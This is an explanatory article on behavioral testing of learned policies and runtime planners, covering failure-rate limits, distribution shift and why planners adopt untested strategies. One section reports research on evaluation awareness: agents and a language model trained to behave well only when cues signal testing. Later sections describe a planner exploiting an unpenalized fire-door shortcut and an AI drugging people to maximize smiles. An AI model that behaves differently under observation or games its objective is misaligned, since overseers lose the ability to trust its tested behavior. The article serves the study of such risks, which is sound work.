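# Behavioral testing of learned policies and of systems that plan by runtime search

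## What are a learned policy, a runtime planner and a behavioral test?

Behavioral testing is the practice of judging a system by what it does in trials, without looking inside it. Examiners judge human drivers this way, and engineers use the same method on robots, game-playing programs, self-driving cars and spacecraft software. These systems act in sequence, with each action changing the situation for the next, and they come in two basic designs. A *learned policy* maps a situation to an action using a function that training has fixed in advance. A *runtime planner* chooses an action when it needs one, by predicting where various courses of action would lead and taking the one with the best predicted result. A system of each design can get the same scores on the same tests, but those scores may not justify the same confidence about untested cases.

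### One robot, two ways of choosing

The *state* of a robot that carries parcels through an office building is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, its battery level and whether someone is using the lift. The robot's controller rarely has all of this information, so it relies on observations such as camera images and wheel readings. At each step the controller picks an *action*, such as driving forward, turning left or waiting. A *reward* is a number that scores the step, on a scale that the designers choose. For example, the robot might earn 10 points for delivering a parcel, lose 20 for a collision and lose 1 for every step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of steps.

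A *policy*, in the widest sense, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability distribution over actions. That definition covers planners too, since a planner also turns situations into actions. "Learned policy" is narrower. Training has already set the numbers inside the function, usually the weights of a neural network, and at the moment of action the controller only has to evaluate it. Side by side, the two ways of choosing an action *a* in a state *s* look like this:

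- Learned policy: a = π(s), where training has fixed the function π.
- Runtime planner: a = the first step of the plan (a₁, …, a_H) with the highest predicted return over H steps.

H is the *planning horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the planner predicts and scores. The predictions come from a *world model*, the part of the system that predicts what follows from an action. Programmers can write this model by hand, as they do with the rules of chess, or train it on recorded experience. The *objective* is the quantity by which the planner ranks the predicted results, here the predicted return.

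The robot is now at a junction. The door it has to reach is two steps straight ahead, but a cleaning cart blocks the way. A side corridor on the left leads to the same door in three steps, counting the turn.

With a learned policy, the camera image goes into the network, and a fixed series of arithmetic operations turns it into a score for each action: say 0.61 for waiting, 0.31 for turning left and 0.08 for driving forward. The controller takes the highest, and the robot waits. At no point did the program compute what would happen after the wait. Nor did the reward figures enter into it. They had their effect earlier, in training, when waiting behind carts tended to pay and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make waiting more probable. (Training can also do without rewards. In behavior cloning, people steer the robot by remote control and training makes their recorded actions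 more probable.)

The planner instead compares possible plans. With three actions and a horizon of three steps, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans, few enough to evaluate them all. Its world model predicts that the cart will stay put for two more steps, so every plan that starts with driving forward hits the cart and loses 20 points. The plan "wait, wait, forward" avoids the cart but leaves the parcel one step short of the door, for a return of −3. "Left, forward, forward" reaches the door and has the highest return, 7 (−1 for each of the three steps, plus 10 for the parcel). So the robot turns left. The controller then discards the other two steps, takes in a new observation and searches again, which, as Zhu explains, limits the damage from prediction errors and disturbances. If the side corridor turns out to be full of boxes, the next search takes them into account.

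Neither robot did badly. If the cart leaves when predicted, the robot that waited delivers one step later and gets a return of 6. An observer who checked only for safe delivery would pass both robots.

Most planning problems have far more than 27 possible plans. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are more than ten trillion, too many for a controller to examine before a robot must act. A practical planner examines some of them and acts on the best one it has found. The *search budget* is the number of candidate actions or plans that the planner may examine before it must act.

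### Where the word "amortized" comes from

Much of the literature calls a learned policy *amortized*. To amortize a cost is to spread it over many occasions, and the term came into machine learning through statistical inference. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for a setting where an algorithm does computation in advance so that it can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasted it with "memoryless" algorithms, which process each query from scratch, so answering the same query twice takes twice the work.

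Gershman and Goodman also looked for amortization in people. Their 146 subjects saw a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and judged how likely a given officer was to defect. One of the harder questions contained an easier question as a part. Among subjects who answered the easier question first, answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28). Among subjects who answered it last, they found no significant correlation. Reusing an earlier result saves effort, but it also carries over that result's peculiarities.

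Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, extends the idea to optimization in general, and to control in particular. A planner that meets a state *s* looks for the best action in that state. Training a policy replaces all these separate searches with a single one. It looks for network weights θ that make the following average as high as possible:

average of Q(s, π_θ(s)) over states s drawn from a distribution p(s)

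Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. Amos's definition of the method includes the distribution *p* as well as the objective. A state that is rare under *p* barely affects the average, so training has little influence on what the policy does there. In exchange, the policy is fast. In an example from image modeling, Amos reports that an amortized model solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Once trained, a fully amortized model does not use the objective.

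In 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasted amortized optimization with *direct* optimization. A direct optimizer responds to each situation by searching for the response that scores best on the objective. An amortized optimizer applies a function it has already learned, which maps situations to answers. Millidge's standard examples of direct optimization are planning and tree search. He classes most current machine learning as amortized, including reinforcement learning methods that learn from trial and error without a world model.

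Millidge illustrated the difference by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would then find the best solution to its problem, while an amortized optimizer would find only the best fit to the solutions in its data. A better fit does not help if a good solution lies far from anything in the data. This comparison assumes a fixed dataset. Designers with unlimited computing power could also keep generating training cases, and a policy trained on all of them might come much closer to the planner. But the difference remains for any real training set, and Millidge drew consequences for safety from it, including that a planner's behavior can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior.

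The distinction between a learned policy and a runtime planner depends on what the system computes when it acts, so neither a world model nor repeated computation is enough to show that a system is a planner. Zhu describes methods that train a policy on experience simulated by a learned world model. The finished policy acts without any search because training has amortized the optimization into its weights, so by the definitions above it is a learned policy. Diffusion Policy, a method for robot control, starts from random noise and refines it over many rounds into a sequence of actions. It is also a learned policy, because it never compares the predicted results of alternative actions. Conversely, Millidge allowed that training might produce a network that carries out a search internally. An engineer who relied on the design documents would misclassify such a network as a learned policy.

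### Real systems between the two

Networks that act without a runtime planner are at one end of the range. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two models for controlling robots, start from networks already trained on images and text. They are then trained on human demonstrations to output robot movements as sequences of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. Zhu groups them with Diffusion Policy as direct policy learning.

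Model-predictive control, an established method in control engineering, is at the other end. It is the general form of the planning robot's procedure. The controller computes the best sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out the first action, observes the result, and then computes a new sequence. Engineers traditionally supplied the equations of motion. More recent versions plan with learned models, some of which predict camera images and others only a compressed summary of the scene.

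AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, falls between a learned policy and a runtime planner. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) calls it a "hybrid algorithm", and *hybrid system* is a good name for any planner that uses learned functions to guide its search. AlphaZero's world model is the rules of the game. As *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes, its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's expected result. The network would be a plain learned policy if it played alone, by taking its most probable move, but in AlphaZero it guides Monte Carlo tree search.

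The search grows a tree of positions from the current one through many simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the steps for a search of this type with 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every position taking the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

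Here Q(s,a) is the average result so far of simulations that went through move *a*. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gives the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves *b* in that position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the walk leaves the tree, the network evaluates the new position in one pass. The program then adds the position to the tree and includes its estimated value in the averages along the path that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

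The learned parts prune the search. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the learned policy controls the breadth of the tree and the learned value controls its depth, since the program can stop at a position and use the value estimate instead of playing the game out. A move to which the network gives almost no probability may get no simulations within the search budget, so a hybrid can keep the blind spots of its training. The search also shapes the network. AlphaZero's training pushes the network's move probabilities toward the results of the search, so the network learns to approximate those results without searching.

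A hybrid can rely on either part to a greater or lesser degree. Amos calls models that still use the objective when they run "semi-amortized". In the standard example, training supplies a starting point, and the model then improves it by K small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective fastest. As K increases, the answer depends less on the starting point and more on the objective and the case at hand, so K is in effect a search budget. Language-model agents are harder to place on this range because the text a model writes before acting can itself serve as a plan.

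### What a behavioral test fixes

A *behavioral test* judges a system only by what it does. The tester puts the system in a situation, records its actions and their results, and applies a *test oracle*, the rule or program that decides whether the behavior was acceptable. For the delivery robot, the oracle might require that the parcel arrive within ten minutes and that the robot touch nothing on the way. An oracle checks only what its rule covers, so this one would pass a robot that cut through a meeting to save time.

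The tester also has to choose the situations. The *test distribution* is the range of test conditions and how often each occurs, such as how many runs have a cart in the corridor and how many have a low battery. It doesn't have to match the distribution *p* on which a policy was trained or the conditions the robot will meet in service.

When a planner is tested, the conditions include its horizon and search budget as well as the building. A learned policy in the strict sense has neither setting. If the horizon at the junction is shortened from three steps to two, no plan reaches the door. Every plan that avoids a collision then scores −2, so turning left ties with waiting. Which one the robot does depends on how the programmer chose to break ties, even though the corridor, cart, world model and objective have not changed. A report of the test is therefore incomplete unless it gives the horizon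 and search budget.

Such settings appear in published evaluations of AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 100-game matches against leading programs, with one minute of thinking time per move. Faster hardware can run more simulations in that minute, so the program may choose a different move with the same code. How the program selects a move after searching can also vary. In its final evaluations, *Diversifying AI* had the program always take the top-ranked move. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* describes a version that picks its move at random, in proportion to probabilities from the search, in both testing and training.

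Suppose the robot has passed 500 trials, with every setting recorded, and the building's owners then install a glass door in the side corridor. No trial included a glass door, so anyone who still expects safe deliveries is relying on a *generalization assumption*, a premise that links the 500 trials to the new case. For the learned policy, the assumption might be that the network responds to a corridor with a glass door much as it responded to the corridors in the trials. The planner would need a different assumption, because its next action depends on what its world model predicts about glass and on which plans it has time to compare.

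## What do passed tests show about any system, whatever its design?

A run of passed tests puts an upper limit on how often a system fails under the test conditions. The calculation uses only the number of tests and their results, so it is the same for a learned policy and a runtime planner.

### The limit from a run of clean tests

Suppose the delivery robot fails in an unknown fraction p of the trials that testers might draw at random. It then succeeds in a single trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the robot succeeds in all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

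If p were 1%, the robot would get through 500 trials without a failure only about once in 150 attempts, so a clean run is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If p were 0.1%, a clean run of 500 would happen 61% of the time, and seeing one would hardly count against that rate at all. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

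For 500 trials the limit is 0.6%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of about 0.1%, and lowering the limit by another factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

95% confidence means that if the true failure rate is above the limit, a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the testers would also have to say how likely they thought various failure rates were before the trials began. The limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate either, since a robot that never fails gets the same 0.6% limit after 500 trials.

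*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to learned policies, judged only by their behavior, with a less demanding standard. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. Testers who see some failures need more episodes, and the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the rate they want to certify.

*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines a planning system's reliability as the probability that it plans and carries out a successful response to a request before a deadline. Under this definition, a search that runs out of time is a failure even if the program has no bugs.

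The formula also gives the chance that a faulty system passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would pass StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets the paper reviews had 2,100. For a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are that large.

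### What the limit takes for granted

The trials have to be independent. Suppose the 500 trials used only ten floor layouts, fifty times each, and the layout alone determined whether the robot succeeded. The testers would then have ten independent results instead of 500, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 0.6%. This is a practical problem in AI testing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task. In another, Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini described tests that allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. A reader can't use these counts directly as n in the formula. A 0% published without a count is worse, because it may be a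 small number rounded down.

The system must also stay the same. If the owners retrain the robot's network or correct its world model, the 500 trials are evidence about the old robot. They may still be relevant to the new one, but only if somebody can argue that the change didn't matter.

The limit applies only to failures that the test oracle can detect. Medicine has the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug studies, gives the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial reported, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If an oracle has a 50% chance of catching each failure, the limit doubles, so 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The delivery robot's oracle had no rule about meetings, so no number of clean deliveries can show how often the robot cuts through one.

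Finally, the conditions in deployment (the system's use outside testing) have to come from the test distribution. Even methods for anticipating surprises can depend on this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next input will produce a previously unseen kind of failure. Testers recalculate the limit as results come in and stop when it falls below a chosen threshold. In the basic version, all inputs are independent draws from one distribution. It therefore covers only the unknown failures that this distribution would eventually produce, and not those caused by a glass door if the distribution never includes one.

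*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives limits of this kind for AI agents and says their main risk is that people will treat them as unconditional claims of safety. Its certificates depend on modeling assumptions and "transport" assumptions, neither of which audits test. Transport assumptions are generalization assumptions, since they assume that a result from one setting holds in another.

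### When deployment differs from the tests

If the testers know how far deployment differs from their tests, they can still calculate a limit. Write P(x) for the probability of condition x in testing, D(x) for its probability in deployment, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails under that condition. The failure rate in testing is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all conditions, and the failure rate in deployment is the sum of D(x)f(x). The difference between them is

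deployment rate − tested rate = Σ (D(x) − P(x)) · f(x)

This difference is largest if the system always fails under the conditions that are more common in deployment and never fails under those that are less common. In that case it equals the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. To calculate the distance, take every condition that is more common in deployment than in testing, and add up how much more probable each one is. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no conditions in common. This gives the bound

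failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in testing + total variation distance

Suppose the robot has passed 3,000 independent trials, which gives a limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, and the owners then install glass doors that it will meet on 5% of its deliveries. The other 95% have the same mix of conditions as the trials. The total variation distance between trial and deployment conditions is 5%, so the failure rate in deployment may be as high as 5.1%, about fifty times the tested limit. The rate would come close to 5.1% if the robot failed at every glass door.

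Running more trials without glass doors barely lowers the upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. After three million such trials without a failure, the limit for the tested conditions would be 0.0001%, but the limit for deployment would still be a little over 5%. Trials with glass doors would help far more. Just 300 of them without a failure would put the failure rate at the doors below about 1%, and the doors' contribution to the overall rate below about 0.05%.

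A shift of the same size is much less serious if it only changes how often conditions from the trials occur. Suppose someone was using the lift in 5% of the trials and this rises to 10% in deployment, with no other change. The total variation distance is again 5%, and the bound again gives 5.1%. But no condition is more than twice as common in deployment as it was in testing, so the failure rate can't be more than twice the tested rate, or 0.2%.

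For a planner, each condition x includes the planning horizon and the search budget. Suppose every trial used a horizon of three steps, and the owners then set it to ten. Although the building and the deliveries are the same, no condition in deployment has the same horizon as any condition in the trials. The total variation distance is therefore 1, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to 100% and gives no information. A search budget that no test used has the same effect. The robot may work better with the longer horizon, and there may be good reasons to expect that, but they would have to come from something other than the count of passed trials.

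A learned policy can end up in the same position. If the owners fit a camera with a different lens, every image that reaches the network may differ from every image in the trials. The distance is again 1. An engineer might argue that the network ignores such differences, or that a longer horizon only improves a planner's choices. Each argument is a generalization assumption, and it needs evidence about how the system works or tests under the new conditions. (How to choose tests that cover a planner's possible situations is a hard problem in itself.)

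### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Even if testing matched deployment perfectly, the number of tests needed would still be an obstacle. Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, where a failure can kill everyone on board. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that only just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so testers running one copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years, and they noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

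Even if a system never fails during testing, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence takes 300 million hours of testing by the rule of three, or about 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli's figures also depend on the favorable assumption that the probability of failure is the same for every input. If it changes during a mission, testers have more to measure.

They also examined two proposed shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers repair bugs. In an experiment by other researchers, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But later bugs cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

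The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could show that the failures were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. For more reliable programs, joint failures could be too rare for any feasible test to detect and still too frequent for an aircraft. In Butler and Finelli's example, joint failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a century of testing would most likely show none.

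Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about civil aircraft equipment with a required failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They found that combining testing with other evidence, including design redundancy and good engineering practice, supported stronger claims than any one kind of evidence alone. In some real applications, the combined evidence still fell short of the requirement, often by several orders of magnitude.

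What testing can support depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation someone can pay for. Looking back on this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that it set a fixed limit, including the figures of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that others had attributed to them. They acknowledged that cheap computing had made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, the important doubt becomes whether the simulation and the oracle are right. A billion successful simulated deliveries would give a tiny failure rate for the simulated building, but if the simulator treats glass doors as open space, the robot might pass every test by driving into them.

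### Different systems that pass the same tests

These limits concern how often a system fails. Testers may also want to know what kind of system they have, which is difficult for a different reason. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyzes this as a problem of identification. In the paper, a "hypothesis" is a full account of how a system would behave in every possible history of interaction, along with whatever objectives or constraints produce that behavior. The question is whether results from tests that cover some of these histories can single out one hypothesis.

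His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tests cover only a finite set of histories.
- Some of the possible systems can make their behavior depend on signals that correlate with being tested.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every tested history and differ on some untested ones.

If two hypotheses about a system predict the same responses throughout the tested histories, no behavioral test confined to those histories can distinguish them. The probability of any test record depends on what the testers do and how the system responds, so each possible record has the same probability under both hypotheses. No rule for reading the records can therefore do better than chance at identifying the correct one. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the repeated records also have the same probabilities under both. Passing leaves the testers with a set of hypotheses that fit the results, which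 Santos-Grueiro calls the indistinguishability set.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, that two such systems are possible. If they are, it follows almost immediately that the tests can't distinguish them. The substantive question is whether the rival hypotheses are realistic, and Santos-Grueiro offers two illustrations.

In the first, simulated agents cross a 10 × 10 grid to a goal and must avoid squares of lava. The test layouts always have guardrails along the bridge, but in deployment the guardrails are there only half of the time. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. A second agent takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed in 0.009% and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.381%. If the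 layouts were otherwise alike, the total variation distance between test and deployment was 50%, so the second agent came close to the worst case that the shift bound allows. The first agent still rarely failed under the same shift, and the testers could not have used the test results to tell which of the two they had.

The second illustration is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which Santos-Grueiro trained to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model switched correctly on every new prompt. When he reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases, mostly because it stopped producing labels at all. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a system whose behavior depends on a sign of testing. Santos-Grueiro also argues that, since about 1,500 examples were enough, training's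 general tendency to favor simple solutions won't reliably rule such systems out. The experiment gives only limited support for this argument, because the training examples explicitly taught the switch and so reveal little about how often one would arise without them.

Santos-Grueiro calls this dependence *evaluation awareness*. His definition requires only that behavior vary with something that correlates with the tests, such as guardrails or the format of a prompt, so the term also covers systems that don't represent the fact that anyone is testing them. A brittle network that learned to rely on guardrails meets the definition, and so does a system that pursues a different objective when it detects no test. Test results alone can't distinguish these cases.

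He also derives a limit in the other direction. If a system's observations carry little information about whether it is in testing or deployment, its behavior can't differ much between them. The total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is that information in nats. If observations always reveal the setting, I is 0.69 and the formula gives no useful limit. To guarantee a difference of at most 5%, I must be at most 0.00125, less than 0.2% of that maximum. Realistic tests therefore leave less room for hidden differences, but they must be very realistic for the formula to give a tight limit.

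Santos-Grueiro accepts test scores as valid estimates of performance within the tests. He explicitly does not claim that behavioral tests are useless, or that good behavior in a test is a sign of deception. The theorem also doesn't assign a probability to any member of the indistinguishability set, so a dangerous hypothesis can remain in the set even if it is far-fetched.

Testers can shrink the set of hypotheses by adding new histories, looking at the system's internal computation, or ruling out hypotheses in advance. Santos-Grueiro allows that identification might become possible again if the class of possible systems is restricted enough. Which hypotheses testers can rule out in advance depends partly on whether the system is a learned policy or a runtime planner. His theorem treats both as rules that turn histories into actions, just as the 3/n limit and the shift bound treat both as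 sources of passes and failures. But an engineer who knows that the delivery robot picks the plan with the highest predicted return can discard every hypothesis in which it rejects a plan that it has examined and predicted to be better. Knowing that the robot runs a trained network doesn't justify discarding those hypotheses.

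## Why can a planner adopt a strategy that no test showed?

Millidge claimed that, given enough computing power, a planner's behavior can diverge arbitrarily far from what it did before. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a later version of his essay, repeats the claim and contrasts planners with learned policies, whose behavior in new situations should mostly stay close to their past behavior.

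A planner ranks plans by predicted return, regardless of which ones it has used before. If an unfamiliar plan scores even a hundredth of a point higher than the usual one, the planner switches to it. A new strategy can therefore appear whenever something changes the ranking after testing ends.

### A longer horizon

Suppose the delivery robot has an arm, and its designers now score it on a simpler scale. The robot earns 1 point per step on its ordinary round. It could instead spend five steps, earning nothing, to fetch a wedge and prop open a fire door. The open door creates a shortcut that lets it earn 3 points per step from then on. The designers never thought of this, so their objective doesn't penalize it.

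Over a horizon of H steps, the round scores H points. The fire-door plan scores nothing up to H = 5, and 3 × (H − 5) = 3H − 15 points for longer horizons.

| Horizon H | Ordinary round | Fire-door plan | Margin for the round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | round |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | round |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | round |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | round |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | round |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | −1 | fire door |

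The robot does its round at every horizon up to 7, and running more trials would not change that. At a horizon of 8, it props open the door. It keeps to this plan when it searches again after the first step. Only four steps that earn no points then remain, so continuing is worth 3 × (8 − 4) = 12 points, compared with 8 for going back to the round.

Behavioral tests at horizons of 5, 6 and 7 would not have shown that a switch was coming, because they record only what the robot does, and it does the same thing at all three. The margin would have given some warning. It falls from 5 to 3 to 1 over those horizons, and extending that trend predicts a switch at 8. But the margin is a poor guide at shorter horizons. It rises from 1 to 5 as the horizon goes from one step to five, so an engineer who looked only at those figures would conclude that the fire-door plan was becoming less attractive.

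A planner that makes the same choice at a short horizon and a long one can still choose differently at a horizon in between. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. A planner that adds up rewards over one step goes left, because 10 is more than 0. Over two steps, it goes right, for a total of 50. Over three steps, the right branch totals 0 and the planner goes left again. Tests at horizons of one and three steps would therefore show only the left branch.

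Samiei and colleagues use a *discount factor* in their own calculation, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A low γ has much the same effect as a short horizon. The left branch is still worth 10, and the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². The best choice is left at γ = 0.2, right from 0.3 to 0.7, and left at 0.8.

Engineers have good reasons to change a planner's horizon. In Samiei and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the best discount factors for collecting scattered rewards corresponded to horizons of 16 and 32 steps. When the task had a large, distant reward that disappeared after a time limit, 128 steps worked best. Those agents had learned their values in training, so changing the discount factor meant retraining them. With a runtime planner, engineers can change the horizon after the tests by editing one number.

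A short horizon can also hide which objective a planner has. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner whose objective is reward alone with one whose objective also includes information gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two behaved identically on two test problems, making about two observations in one and about six in the other. At 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 22 percentage points higher on the first problem and 7 points higher on the second. Tests run only at 0.9 would have left both planners in Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishability set.

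### A larger search budget

A planner can adopt a strategy that no test showed even if nobody changes its horizon setting. Many planners search as far ahead as their time budget allows, so faster hardware lengthens the horizon.

Suppose the robot has four possible actions at each step, and its planner examines every sequence of actions, one step deeper at a time, until the budget runs out. It then acts on the last depth that it completed. Each situation that the search examines is a *node*. A full search to depth d, counting the present situation, takes

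1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^d = (4^(d+1) − 1) / 3 nodes

Searching to a depth of 6 takes 5,461 nodes, a depth of 7 takes 21,845, and a depth of 8 takes 87,381. A robot tested with a budget of 20,000 nodes plans six steps ahead and does its round. With 80,000 nodes, four times the budget, it plans seven steps ahead and still does its round. With 90,000 nodes, it plans eight steps ahead and heads for the fire door.

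If the designers set the budget in seconds, a new processor alone could cause the switch. A robot that shares its processor with another program may also fall back from eight steps to seven, and its behavior could then depend on how busy the processor is.

### How a learned prior delays a new strategy

New strategies are slower to appear in hybrid systems such as AlphaZero, because their networks steer the search toward familiar moves. The delay follows from AlphaZero's selection rule, which in shorter notation is

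Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move. P is the network's probability for the move, also called the move's *prior*. For a move that the search has never tried, n is 0 and the second term is cP√N. This term grows as the search continues, and the search first tries the move when the term makes up the difference between the move's starting value and the leading move's score.

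If c = 1.25 and the gap is 0.05, on a scale where a win counts as 1, the search first visits a move when √N = 0.05 / (1.25 × P). It first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after 16 visits to the position, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 after 160,000. A search with 1,600 simulations would never try a move with a prior below 0.001.

These figures assume that the gap and c stay constant. In a real search the gap changes as results come in, and c may change too. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the version of the rule used in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its world model. In that version, c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, which reduces the 160,000 visits to about 43,000 and leaves the 16 unchanged. N counts only visits to the position where the move becomes available, so the wait in simulations can be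 much longer. If only one simulation in 100 reaches that position, 160,000 visits take 16 million simulations.

Visiting a better move once doesn't change what AlphaZero plays, either, because it plays the move with the most visits. If the old favorite has received nearly all of the 160,000 visits, a better move needs about as many again to overtake it, for a total of roughly 320,000. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) lists among the method's weaknesses that the search may find a promising position but need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it.

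The same paper shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to a trade-off between choosing moves with high estimated values and staying close to the network's prior probabilities. The weight on staying close falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so a hundred times as many simulations cut it to about a tenth.

When a hybrid is tested with a small search budget, its behavior mostly reflects what its network learned. With a much larger budget, the same network and code behave more like a pure planner, so the small-budget tests are less useful for predicting what the hybrid will do.

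### New options and changes in the world

A planner can also change its strategy when the horizon and budget are the same as in the tests. Suppose the horizon is 7, at which the robot normally does its round, but a cleaner leaves the wedge beside the fire door. Propping the door open now takes four steps instead of five, so that plan is worth 3 × (7 − 4) = 9 points. The round is still worth 7, so the robot props the door open.

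A change that doesn't involve the door can also lead the robot to choose the fire-door plan. If the lift breaks down and the ordinary round earns only half a point per step, seven steps earn 3.5 points, less than the 6 points for the original fire-door plan. Testers may have tried the robot with the lift broken and the fire door locked, and with the lift working and the door unlocked, and it would have passed both tests. A planner compares all the plans it has found, so making one worse can lead it to choose any of the others.

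Replanning is another source of new behavior. The planner searches again at every step and takes only the first action of each plan, so it may never have evaluated the full sequence of actions it ends up taking.

New equipment gives a planner new actions. If the robot had no arm during testing, no plan could include the wedge, and the designers could have added the arm later for a harmless purpose such as pressing lift buttons. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this as "more possibilities, more problems." The option that scores highest on an objective may be good in a small set of options and terrible in a larger one. In the entry's example, an AI system chooses whatever makes people smile. While its abilities are limited, it scores highest by performing its tasks well, but once it can do more, giving people heroin scores higher.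 The objective is the same in both cases, and good behavior in the first was not evidence that the objective was right.

### Errors at the edge of the horizon

The new plans described so far did earn more points. Others have only looked better because the planner stopped predicting too early. Berliner (1973) named this problem the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. A chess program that can't search to the end of the game must estimate the value of the position where it stops, and that estimate doesn't account for a disaster one move later.

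*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example of a program that looks three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* notes that any human player can see this at once. If White retreats the bishop immediately, the pawn move that traps it falls within the three plies, and the program counts the bishop as lost. But the program finds that it can first push a pawn to attack a knight, a threat Black has to answer. The retreat then comes on the third ply, where the search stops. The program's final check looks only for captures, and Black can't capture the bishop yet, so the program scores it as safe.

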